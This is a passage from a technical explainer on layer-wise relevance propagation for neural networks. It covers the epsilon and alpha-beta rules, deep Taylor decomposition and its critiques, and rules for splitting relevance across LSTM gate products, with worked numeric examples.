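Without a bias, the absorbed fraction is $\varepsilon/(|z_j| + \varepsilon)$. If the contributions were 30 and −20, the same stabiliser would absorb only about 5%. Relevance therefore disappears mainly at neurons whose contributions are weak or largely cancel, and a large $\varepsilon$ leaves only the most prominent inputs in the heatmap. In experiments on film reviews, Arras and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which absorbs about 0.1% at a neuron whose contributions add up to 1.

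Biases absorb relevance too. Arras and colleagues treat a bias as the weight of an extra neuron that always has the value 1. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its output is 2, and without a stabiliser it sends 3 to $a_1$, −2 to $a_2$ and 1 to the bias neuron. Nothing lies below the bias neuron, so its relevance stays there, and the inputs receive a total of 1 instead of 2. A negative bias has the opposite effect. If the bias is −0.5, the output is 0.5 but the inputs still receive a total of 1. Relevance is therefore conserved at the inputs only up to the amount that biases and stabilisers absorb or add. An unrolled recurrent network uses the same biases at every step, so they can absorb or add relevance many times in one backward pass.

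An elementwise activation function, such as tanh or the rectifier (ReLU) $\max(0, z)$, has only one input, so LRP passes the relevance through it unchanged. If the example neuron used tanh, its output would be $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, and its messages without a stabiliser would be 2.28 and −1.52, still in the ratio 3 to −2. The activation function still affects the result, because it determines the neuron's output and therefore how much relevance arrives from above. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that most methods of this type treat activation functions as the identity when propagating relevance backwards, even when the functions are curved.

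A second neuron shows how messages add up. Let $h_1$ be the original example neuron, with an output of 1, and let $h_2 = \max(0,\, a_1 + a_2)$, with an output of 3. The prediction score is $2h_1 + h_2 = 5$, so $h_1$ gets a relevance of 2 and $h_2$ gets 3. The messages to $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 6 and −4 from $h_1$, and 1 and 2 from $h_2$. The relevance of $a_1$ is therefore $6 + 1 = 7$ and that of $a_2$ is $-4 + 2 = -2$, which add up to the prediction score of 5.

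### The alpha-beta rule

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation that later papers use, with $+$ and $-$ marking the positive and negative parts, it is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\quad \beta \ge 0$$

One denominator is the sum of all positive contributions and the other is the sum of all negative contributions, including the bias. Numbers of the same sign cannot cancel, so the denominators are less likely to come close to zero. The original paper wrote a plus sign between the two terms and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so readers need to check which convention a paper follows.

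For the example neuron, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ give scores of 1 and 0, while $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ give 2 and −1. The user can thus control how much negative evidence appears in the heatmap. If a neuron has no negative contributions, however, there is no input to receive the negative share, and with $\alpha = 2$ the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received.

The alpha-beta rule works best when activations are never negative, as in a ReLU network, but recurrent networks usually use tanh. Suppose a tanh neuron receives contributions of 2 and −3. Its output is $\tanh(-1) = -0.76$, and a weight of −1 turns this into a contribution of 0.76 to the prediction score. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule assigns all 0.76 to the input that contributed 2. Yet that input lowered the score, which would have been 0.995 without it. The epsilon-rule correctly gives it negative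 relevance. Work on recurrent networks has generally used the epsilon-rule for the weighted sums.

### Why conservation is not enough

Many bad explanations conserve relevance. In their paper on deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues describe one rule that spreads the prediction score evenly over all inputs and another that gives the whole score to the first pixel of the image. Both rules conserve relevance but explain nothing, because the shares do not depend on the weights or on what the inputs contain. Applied to a sentence, the even spread would always give "the" as much relevance as "hate". When the prediction score is positive, neither rule gives any input a negative score, so forbidding negative scores would not exclude them either.

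Bach and colleagues gave an example of a rule that does use the weights. It divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the example neuron, this gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4, so $a_2$ gets credit for 40% of an output that it lowered.

| Rule | Score of $a_1$ | Score of $a_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-rule, $\varepsilon = 0$ | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon-rule, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 2 | −1.33 | 0.67 |
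| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Absolute contributions | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Even spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everything to the first input | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon-rule with a stabiliser, which researchers use in practice, is the only rule in the table that fails to conserve relevance. The table also shows that one heatmap may not be enough to identify a bad rule. Giving all the relevance to the first input produces the same scores here as the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$, and the two would differ only with other weights or inputs.

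Bach and colleagues suggested also requiring that, when a neuron's relevance and weighted sum are both positive, a larger positive contribution receive at least as much relevance as a smaller one. This excludes the rule that favours the first input but still allows the even spread, because equal shares meet the requirement. Montavon and colleagues concluded that nobody can write down every property a meaningful heatmap should have, so part of a heatmap's meaning has to come from the algorithm that produces it.

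Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input, also divide a fixed total among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) groups both methods with LRP and concludes that all three preserve the same total but distribute it differently. However, LRP divides $f(x)$, while the other two divide the difference between $f(x)$ and the output for a reference input.

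In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) proved that the common LRP rules all solve the same optimisation problem. Among all the ways of sending relevance down the network that satisfy conservation, each rule gives the one closest to a reference flow taken from the forward pass, and each rule corresponds to a different reference. This explains how the rules are related, but a user still has to choose the reference.

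Researchers have chosen rules largely by experiment. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues reported that $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on one image classifier, while $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ was more stable on a deeper one. Arras and colleagues recommend the epsilon-rule with a small $\varepsilon$ for convolutional networks that classify text. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the rule for each layer is a design choice that users should justify.

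### Is LRP the same as gradient × input?

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues introduced the idea that LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) repeated the claim, stating that the original LRP rules, without the changes made for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor. In their 2019 comparison of explanation methods for recurrent networks, Arras and colleagues called the general claim inaccurate. The original proof is sound, but its conditions do not hold for an LSTM.

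To see why, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. Let $g$ be the activation function, so that $a_j = g(z_j)$. With no stabiliser, the epsilon-rule gives

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{g(z_j)}{z_j}\,c_j$$

Backpropagation computes the gradient $\delta_i$ with almost the same formula:

$$\delta_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,g'(z_j)\,\delta_j$$

LRP and backpropagation both start with 1 at the output, and differ only in that LRP uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its weighted sum where backpropagation uses the slope of the activation function. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved this form of the result in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. This form also makes LRP easy to program, because one can replace the derivative of each activation function with this ratio, run ordinary backpropagation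 and multiply the result by the inputs.

For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so the two methods give the same scores. In the network with a prediction score of 5, the gradient is 7 for $a_1$ and −1 for $a_2$. Multiplying by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives 7 and −2, the same scores as LRP. The scores still match with max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, if LRP assigns all the relevance to that value. They would also match in a recurrent network with ReLU units and no gates.

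The two methods must also treat biases alike for their scores to match. With a bias of 1, the example neuron's gradient × input scores are 3 and −2, and LRP gives the same scores if its denominator includes the bias. If the denominator leaves out the bias, the inputs receive the full output of 2, and the LRP scores become 6 and −4.

A stabiliser breaks the equality even in a ReLU network. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the stabiliser replaces the ReLU's slope of 1 with $z/(z + \varepsilon)$, where $z$ is the neuron's weighted sum. This damps barely active neurons most strongly. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor is 0.67 for a neuron with a weighted sum of 1, but 0.02 for one with a weighted sum of 0.01.

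A stabiliser can make heatmaps steadier. If $a_2$ in the one-neuron example rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the output falls only from 0.01 to 0, but the gradient × input scores jump from 3 and −2.99 to 0. With a stabiliser of 0.5, the scores at $a_2 = 2.99$ are only 0.06 and −0.06. Gibaru and Nyiri observed such instability on VGG-16, an image classifier built from ReLU and max-pooling units. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the heatmap by 1.5% under LRP without a stabiliser, which is equivalent to gradient × input on this network. Under the other rules they tested, the heatmap changed by 0.06 to 0.11%.

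For tanh, the ratio and the slope are nearly equal close to zero but diverge as the neuron saturates. At a weighted sum of 3, the ratio is 0.33 and the slope is 0.01. Ancona and colleagues point out that the ratio equals the average slope between zero and the weighted sum, so it remains substantial where the function is flat.

For the one-bit memory from the previous section, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, gradient × input gives the first input a score of about 0.00000002. LRP without a stabiliser gives that input the whole final state, 0.957, because the ten zeros that followed contributed nothing. Occlusion also gives 0.957 here, but it disagrees with LRP on the original one-neuron example, where it gives 1 and −2.

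The logistic sigmoid causes a different problem, because it outputs 0.5 when its weighted sum is 0. At a weighted sum of 0.01, the ratio of output to weighted sum is about 50, and it grows without limit as the sum approaches zero unless a stabiliser bounds it. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon-rule failed to produce meaningful heatmaps for digit classifiers with sigmoid units, because the scores concentrated on a few pixels. In a standard LSTM the sigmoids are in the gates, so this problem arises only if the rule for products sends relevance to the gates.

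The equivalence also fails when a neuron multiplies two others. The ratio formula does not cover such products, and ordinary backpropagation does not conserve relevance there, because gradient × input counts the product's output twice. Ancona and colleagues nevertheless used ordinary backpropagation for the products when they tested LRP on an LSTM, so Arras and colleagues consider those results inconclusive for recurrent networks.

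The ratio formula also does not cover the alpha-beta rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead relates that rule to the gradient by describing each as the outcome of a game in which two players choose paths from the output of a ReLU network back to its inputs.

### Contextual decomposition

An output can also be divided during the forward pass. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition for LSTMs. The user picks a phrase, which may be a single word, and the method splits every hidden state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a remainder:

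$$h_t = h_t^{\text{phrase}} + h_t^{\text{rest}}$$

It splits the cell states in the same way. After the last word, the phrase's score for class $c$ is $w_c^\top h_T^{\text{phrase}}$, where $w_c$ holds the output layer's weights for that class.

The difficulty is to split nonlinear functions. For $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$, Murdoch and colleagues average the effect of adding $y_1$ before $y_2$ and after it:

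$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both terms are 4, each gets about 0.5, so this step can handle saturation. For most products of a gate and a signal, the method splits both factors and multiplies out the terms. Suppose the phrase contributes 0.5 to a gate and 0.6 to a signal, and everything else contributes 0.2 to the gate and 0.3 to the signal. The product is 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.63. The phrase gets 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.30, and everything else gets the remaining 0.33, including 0.27 that arises from the phrase and its context together.

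Contextual decomposition is meant to keep these interactions apart. In a restaurant or shop review containing "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods Murdoch and colleagues tried scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. They also compared word scores with the weights of a linear classifier of film reviews, and found a correlation of 0.76 for contextual decomposition and 0.72 for integrated gradients. Arras and colleagues object that such a classifier ignores word order, which an LSTM can use, so a high correlation need not mean a better explanation.

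The two parts add up exactly to the hidden state, but how it is divided between them is partly a matter of convention. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) warns that the method only approximates a word's effect because words interact nonlinearly. The scores of single words also may not add up to the prediction score, since each word's interactions with the others are counted in the remainder. Each word or phrase needs its own forward pass, so scoring every word of a 30-word sentence takes 30 passes, whereas LRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

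## Root points and the deep Taylor derivation of the rules

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) is an attempt to derive from calculus how a neuron should divide its relevance among its inputs. It compares the neuron's actual inputs with a reference point at which the neuron outputs zero, and assigns each input its part of the difference. This provides a mathematical interpretation of several existing rules, but critics have shown that the same reasoning can support almost any rule.

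### Expanding a whole network at once

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point $\tilde x$ by its value and its slopes there:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder collects the higher-order terms, most of which involve several inputs at once. A root point is a point where $f(\tilde x) = 0$. Expanding there removes the first term, and the prediction score becomes a sum with one term per input, plus the remainder. These terms are the relevances:

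$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the choice of root point with a hypothetical building detector. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, because then only the building's pixels could receive relevance. They therefore look for the root nearest to the input. For a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root has the same direction as $x - \tilde x$, so no input variable receives negative relevance.

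Finding such a root for a whole network is hard. The search needs many evaluations of the network and can get stuck because there may be many local solutions. The nearest root may differ too little from the input for a person to interpret the change, and the gradient of a deep network is noisy from one point to the next. The remainder can also be large. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the only root is 0, where the slope is 0, so the input gets a score of 0 and the remainder is the entire output of 9.

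Montavon and colleagues tried the approach on a network with one hidden layer. They trained it to output 100 when an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9, and 0 when it contained only the distractor. They accepted the nearest point at which the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value as an approximate root. The expansion put most of the relevance on the correct digit but lost a large fraction of the total. With a second hidden layer, the heatmaps became noisy and incomplete.

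ReLU networks without biases have no remainder problem, because doubling their input doubles their output. Scaling the input towards zero brings the output towards zero but leaves the gradient unchanged. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues show that a Taylor expansion at a point scaled close to zero in this way gives exactly gradient × input. For a ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, these scores jump from 2 and 0 at (2, 1.99) to 0 and 2 at (1.99, 2).

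### Sensitivity analysis as an expansion

The squared gradients of sensitivity analysis come from the same formula if the expansion point lies extremely close to the input. Take a small step $\delta$ from $x$ in the direction in which $f$ falls fastest, to $\xi = x - \delta\,\nabla f(x)$. If $f$ is linear over this short distance, the expansion becomes

$$f(x) = f(\xi) + \sum_i \delta \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

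The example neuron from the previous section, $h = \max(0,\, 3a_1 - a_2)$ with inputs (1, 2), has an output of 1 and a gradient of (3, −1). With $\delta = 0.001$, the expansion point is (0.997, 2.001), where the output is 0.99. The inputs receive 0.009 and 0.001, and the remaining 0.99 stays in the term $f(\xi)$, which is not assigned to any input. Sensitivity analysis accounts for 1% of the output in this example, and less if $\delta$ is smaller. Montavon and colleagues conclude that only the relative sizes of its scores are meaningful.

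With a longer step ($\delta = 0.1$), the expansion point is (0.7, 2.1), where the output is exactly 0. The scores are now 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to the whole output. DTD expands neurons one at a time because a single neuron is simple enough for the step to reach a root without leaving the linear part of the function.

### One expansion per neuron

DTD uses the same backward pass as LRP but derives the messages from a Taylor expansion. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, finds a root of that function, and expands it around that root. Each term of the expansion is the message to one neuron in the layer below.

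For a ReLU neuron, the roots next to the active region are the points where the weighted sum is zero. The slope changes abruptly there, so DTD uses the slope on the active side. One can reach a root by starting from the actual activations $a$ and moving back along a search direction $v$:

$$\tilde a = a - t\,v, \qquad t = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij} a_i + b_j}{\sum_i w_{ij} v_i}$$

Putting this root into the expansion gives a general propagation rule:

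$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The shares add up to 1 for every search direction that reaches a root, so relevance is conserved. The choice of direction determines which propagation rule results.

The $w^2$-rule takes the shortest route to a root, which runs along the weights, so $v_i = w_{ij}$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

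For the example neuron, $v = (3, -1)$ and $t = 1/10$, so the root is (0.7, 2.1). The first input is 0.3 above its value at the root and has a weight of 3, so its score is 0.9. The second is 0.1 below its value at the root and has a weight of −1, so its score is 0.1.

The second input gets a positive score even though it lowers the output, because it would have lowered the output slightly more at the root. The $w^2$-rule also divides relevance without using the size of the inputs. With inputs of (1, 0), the neuron outputs 3 and the second input gets a relevance score of 0.3 despite being 0. Montavon and colleagues derived this rule for inputs that can take any real value.

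Activations that come out of a ReLU layer cannot be negative, and the nearest root may lie outside that range. The $z^+$-rule therefore moves only the inputs with positive weights, and moves them towards zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

In the example, $v = (1, 0)$ and $t = 1/3$, so the root is $(2/3, 2)$ and the scores are 1 and 0. When activations are non-negative and biases are zero or negative, the resulting rule is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

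Another rule covers inputs with known limits, such as pixel intensities. It searches for a root in the direction of the allowed values that minimise the neuron's weighted sum. If both inputs had to lie between 0 and 3, those values would be (0, 3). The root on the way there would be (0.75, 2.25), giving scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Searching towards the origin instead gives the same scores as the epsilon-rule without a stabiliser.

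| Rule | Search direction | Root point | Score of $a_1$ | Score of $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$-rule | (3, −1) | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rule for inputs from 0 to 3 | (1, −1) | (0.75, 2.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $z^+$-rule | (1, 0) | (0.67, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon-rule, $\varepsilon = 0$ | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |

Montavon and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, the first three rules conserve relevance and never produce negative scores if no bias is positive and the inputs stay within each rule's intended range. The $z^+$-rule also removes the jump in the network that computes the larger of two inputs. At (2, 1.99) it assigns the inputs scores of about 1.005 and 0.995, and at (1.99, 2) the scores swap.

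### The relevance model

At the top of a network with a summing output, each neuron's relevance equals its activation, so its dependence on the layer below is known. Further down, relevance also depends on the layers above. Montavon and colleagues replace this dependence with a simpler function, the relevance model.

They proposed a model that has to be fitted to each network and another that needs no training. The training-free model assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by a positive and roughly constant factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. Under this assumption the relevance is itself the output of a ReLU neuron, with every weight and the bias multiplied by $c_j$:

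$$R_j = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i a_i w_{ij} c_j + b_j c_j\Big)$$

The factor cancels out of the general propagation rule, so the rules for one layer apply unchanged to the next. To continue downwards, the relevance of each lower neuron must again be an activation times a roughly constant factor. Under the $z^+$-rule that factor is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}^+\, \frac{a_j}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, c_j$$

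The lower-layer activation $a_i$ affects $c_i$ only through the sums, and Montavon and colleagues argue that this dilutes its influence. The argument depends on having many inputs. In the two-input example, $c_1 = (3a_1 - a_2)/a_1$, which is 1 for the actual inputs. Raising $a_1$ by 10% raises $c_1$ by 18%, to 1.18, so the factor varies more than the activation.

The derivation also assumes that biases are zero or negative. With a positive bias, a neuron that has only positive weights and non-negative inputs can never output zero, so no valid root exists. For image classifiers that already had positive biases, Montavon and colleagues let those biases absorb relevance. The tutorial recommends training with non-positive biases and using few fully connected layers, since LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in those layers. The second recommendation is hard to follow in a recurrent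 network, because the step from one hidden state to the next is normally fully connected.

### Do valid root points exist, and do they settle the scores?

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) challenged the foundation of the theory in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions within which it is linear, and its gradient changes at their borders. A first-order expansion is therefore exact only if the root and the input lie in the same region. If they do not, the gradient at the root may be quite different from the gradient at the input, and the error is unbounded.

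Sixt and Landgraf proved that expanding layer by layer does not relax this requirement. The relevance of a neuron depends on the layers above it, so a root must stay within the linear region of all the remaining layers together. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, which leaves little room for roots in a deep network.

The propagation rules do not ensure that the root point lies in the same linear region as the actual inputs. Suppose the layer with the example neuron also contains $\max(0,\, a_1 - 0.8)$, and that this neuron affects the prediction score. It is active for the actual inputs (1, 2) but inactive at (0.7, 2.1), the root of the $w^2$-rule, and at (0.67, 2), the root of the $z^+$-rule. Both roots therefore lie outside the inputs' linear region. Making the biases negative does not guarantee a valid root at the origin either. The neuron $\max(0,\,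 3a_1 - a_2 - 0.5)$ outputs 0 there, but its slope is also 0, whereas it is nonzero at any input that activates the neuron.

To see how often this happens, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three layers of ten ReLU neurons, random weights and non-positive biases. They computed the root points explicitly for 1,000 random inputs and compared the gradients at the roots with those at the inputs. The theory requires the gradients to match every time, but none of the rules they tested achieved this. For one rule, only 38.7% of the roots had the right gradient, and 13.85% produced exactly the same output as the original input, so these roots could not explain the output. A matching gradient is necessary but not sufficient for a root to be in the same region as its input, so the share of roots in the correct region could be even lower. The experiment refutes the theoretical guarantee, but because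 the network was untrained, it does not measure how misleading a trained network's heatmaps are.

Suppose, however, that a user does find valid roots. Sixt and Landgraf then distinguish between roots that stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly and roots that move with it. If the roots stay fixed in every layer of a ReLU network, the whole procedure collapses, apart from a constant term, to

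$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

With a root point at zero, deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) gives gradient × input. Using a fixed root for each linear region would be legitimate and efficient, since the user would have to search for a root only once per region. DTD can therefore reduce to the gradient-based scores it was meant to improve on.

If the root moves, its movement affects the scores further down. Consider a single activation $a$ with slope $s$ and a root $\tilde a(a)$ that depends on it. Its relevance is $s\,(a - \tilde a(a))$, and the expansion in the layer below uses the derivative of this expression:

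$$s\,\big(1 - \tilde a'(a)\big)$$

DTD restricts where the root may lie but not how fast it may move as the activation changes. If the root moves twice as fast as the activation, the derivative becomes $-s$, and all the relevance propagated further down through this path changes sign. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a user can justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots.

For the example neuron, even a single expansion can give very different scores depending on the root point. For any number $q$, the point $(1 - q/3,\; 3 - q)$ is a root and gives the inputs scores of $q$ and $1 - q$, which satisfy conservation. Setting $q$ to 0.5 spreads the relevance evenly, setting it to 0 assigns all the relevance to the input that lowered the output, and setting it to 100 gives scores of 100 and −99.

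Further requirements narrow the choice of root but do not determine it. If the root must have non-negative activations and the scores must not be negative, $q$ can still take any value from 0 to 1. Requiring the nearest root would give $q = 0.9$, but the $z^+$-rule, which Montavon and colleagues recommend for such activations, uses $q = 1$. They chose the rule's search path because the nearest root in a restricted range can be difficult to find. Sixt and Landgraf contrast DTD with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Shapley values are the only method that satisfies a stated set of four axioms, and DTD has no comparable uniqueness result.

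In 2018, Kindermans and colleagues proposed PatternAttribution, which reduces the freedom in choosing a root by learning it from data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains that this helps when an input is a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the target but lets the model cancel noise in another input. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal of 1 plus noise of 2, $x_2$ is the noise alone, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2$. Gradient × input gives 3 and −2. If the root contains only the noise, (2, 2), the scores are 1 and 0. These scores show where the signal is, but they don't show that the model also uses $x_2$. The paper also repeats the warning that, in more complex settings, DTD can produce almost any explanation, depending on the roots.

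*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) treats deep Taylor as the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. It rewrites each layer's scores as an allocation of the terms of a Taylor expansion, including terms that involve several inputs. This makes the method easier to compare with others such as DeepLIFT, but it doesn't explain why a user should prefer that rule's roots.

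### Heatmaps that ignore the later layers

A loosely justified theory could still produce useful heatmaps, but a heatmap should at least depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this by resetting some of the network's weights to random values and computing the heatmap again. If the heatmap barely changes, it cannot be explaining what those weights do.

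Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, analysed eight methods that replace the gradient with modified backward rules and found that the heatmaps of all but DeepLIFT were independent of the weights in later layers. The affected methods included DTD, the alpha-beta rule and PatternAttribution, so learning the root points from data, as PatternAttribution does, had not prevented the problem.

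The reason is easiest to see for the $z^+$-rule. Its backward step through a layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix of shares, in which no entry is negative and every column adds up to 1. Take a layer with two neurons above and two below:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first upper neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second, while the second upper neuron passes on 40% and 60%. Suppose one class starts with all its relevance on the first upper neuron and another with all of it on the second. After one layer, the relevances are (0.7, 0.3) for one class and (0.4, 0.6) for the other. After five such layers, they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the two heatmaps look the same.

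The product of the five matrices has two nearly identical columns. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has rank one and turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. Products of positive matrices approach this form quickly, even when the matrices differ from layer to layer. The later layers can then affect only the overall magnitude of the heatmap's values, which software usually removes when it scales the colours.

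Arras, Osman and Samek offered contrary evidence in 2022 with CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark in which a network answers questions about images of simple objects. The outlines of the objects each question is about give the correct heatmap. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ located these objects particularly well. Arras et al. suggested that the loss of information might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

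Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, close to the original 93.3%. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the right answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind and for a different question. The highlighted area moved when the question changed, but changing the answer, for example from "cube" to "sphere", made no visible difference.

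They traced this to the design of the network. An LSTM encodes the question as a vector, which the network attaches to every pair of image locations before the final layers process them. The question can therefore influence which locations have strong activations, and the heatmap can follow those activations without using anything from the final layers. Both results can be correct, because a heatmap can mark the object the question is about and still show nothing about why the network gave one answer instead of another. CLEVR-XAI tests whether the heatmap marks the object, so a high score on it does not resolve the objection.

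Another response was to mix the rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used the $z^+$-rule for the convolutional layers of an image classifier and the epsilon-rule without a stabiliser for its fully connected layers. The heatmaps then changed with the target class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this but point out that it depends on convolutional layers keeping distant parts of an image separate. If the last convolutional layer has an 8-by-8 grid, the upper layers can make each of the 64 areas brighter or darker, but the pattern within each area stays fixed. A standard RNN has no such grid, since every hidden unit can receive input from every other at each step.

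### How far the objections reach the epsilon-rule on LSTMs

The rank-one argument relies on nonnegative shares, so it does not apply directly to the epsilon-rule, whose shares can be negative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' result also suggests that signed shares help preserve differences between classes. Neither point guarantees that an LSTM heatmap depends on the later layers, because products of signed matrices can also come close to rank one.

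An LSTM has no linear regions, because its tanh and sigmoid functions are curved, and Sixt and Landgraf note that the higher-order terms do not vanish. For a weighted sum of 2, for example, a first-order expansion of tanh at zero gives an output of 2, while the actual output is 0.96. With smooth activation functions, each layer of the recursion also introduces a higher order of derivative, and an unrolled LSTM has at least as many layers as the sentence has words.

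LRP avoids the mismatch because it treats activation functions as the identity. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), which still builds on DTD, explains that this choice is meant to enforce conservation. Conservation is therefore assumed rather than derived, so for a tanh neuron the expansion no longer independently justifies the scores. The paper also names the root point and the treatment of biases as the framework's two main design choices.

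The proof that fixed roots reduce relevance propagation to gradient × input covers ReLU networks but not LSTMs, where the epsilon-rule and gradient × input give different scores. The epsilon-rule still depends on a free choice of root, however, since the origin is one of infinitely many possible roots. Hidden states and word embeddings can also be negative, and Montavon and colleagues derived a different rule, the $w^2$-rule, for that case. Support for using the epsilon-rule on LSTMs must therefore come mainly from experiments.

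Sixt and Landgraf did not test their objections on relevance propagated through a recurrent network. The CLEVR model contained an LSTM, but the heatmaps covered only the image. An easy direct test would be to reset the output layer of a trained LSTM, or switch the target class, and measure how much the words' scores change. A large change would rule out the failure found with positive-only rules, but it would not show that the new scores were correct.

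## Gates and the passage of relevance through a multiplication

The epsilon-rule requires contributions that add up to the neuron's value, so it works for the weighted sums in an LSTM but not for the products of gates and signals, which need a separate rule. For example, if a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of −0.8, occlusion and gradient × input both assign the whole product, −0.72, to each factor, and the two contributions add up to twice the product.

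A product becomes a weighted sum if one factor is treated as a fixed weight. The signal gets all the relevance if the gate's value, 0.9, is the weight, and the gate gets it all if the signal's value, −0.8, is the weight. Multiplication is symmetric, so the choice has to rest on something else, such as the different functions of gates and signals in the network.

### Four rules for a product

Arras and colleagues compared four rules in 2019. In the table, $g$ and $s$ are the gate and signal values, and $R_p$ is the relevance that arrives at their product. The last two columns show the scores for a gate of 0.9, a signal of −0.8 and a relevance of 1.

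| Rule | Relevance of the gate | Relevance of the signal | Gate's score | Signal's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R_p$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R_p$ | 9 | −8 |
| Absolute-value | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Equal halves | $\frac{1}{2}R_p$ | $\frac{1}{2}R_p$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

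The papers call these rules LRP-all, LRP-prop, LRP-abs and LRP-half. All four conserve relevance, so conservation cannot decide between them.

Signal-take-all comes from the 2017 film-review study, while the proportional rule comes from a study of machine translation, *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017). Ding, Liu and colleagues examined a network that translated Chinese into English using GRUs and attention. They wanted to explain its hidden states as well as its output, so they set the relevance of a hidden neuron to its own value and divided this among the Chinese words and the English words already written. For products, they reused the formula for weighted sums, with each factor in place of a weighted input. They gave no reason for this choice and added no stabiliser.

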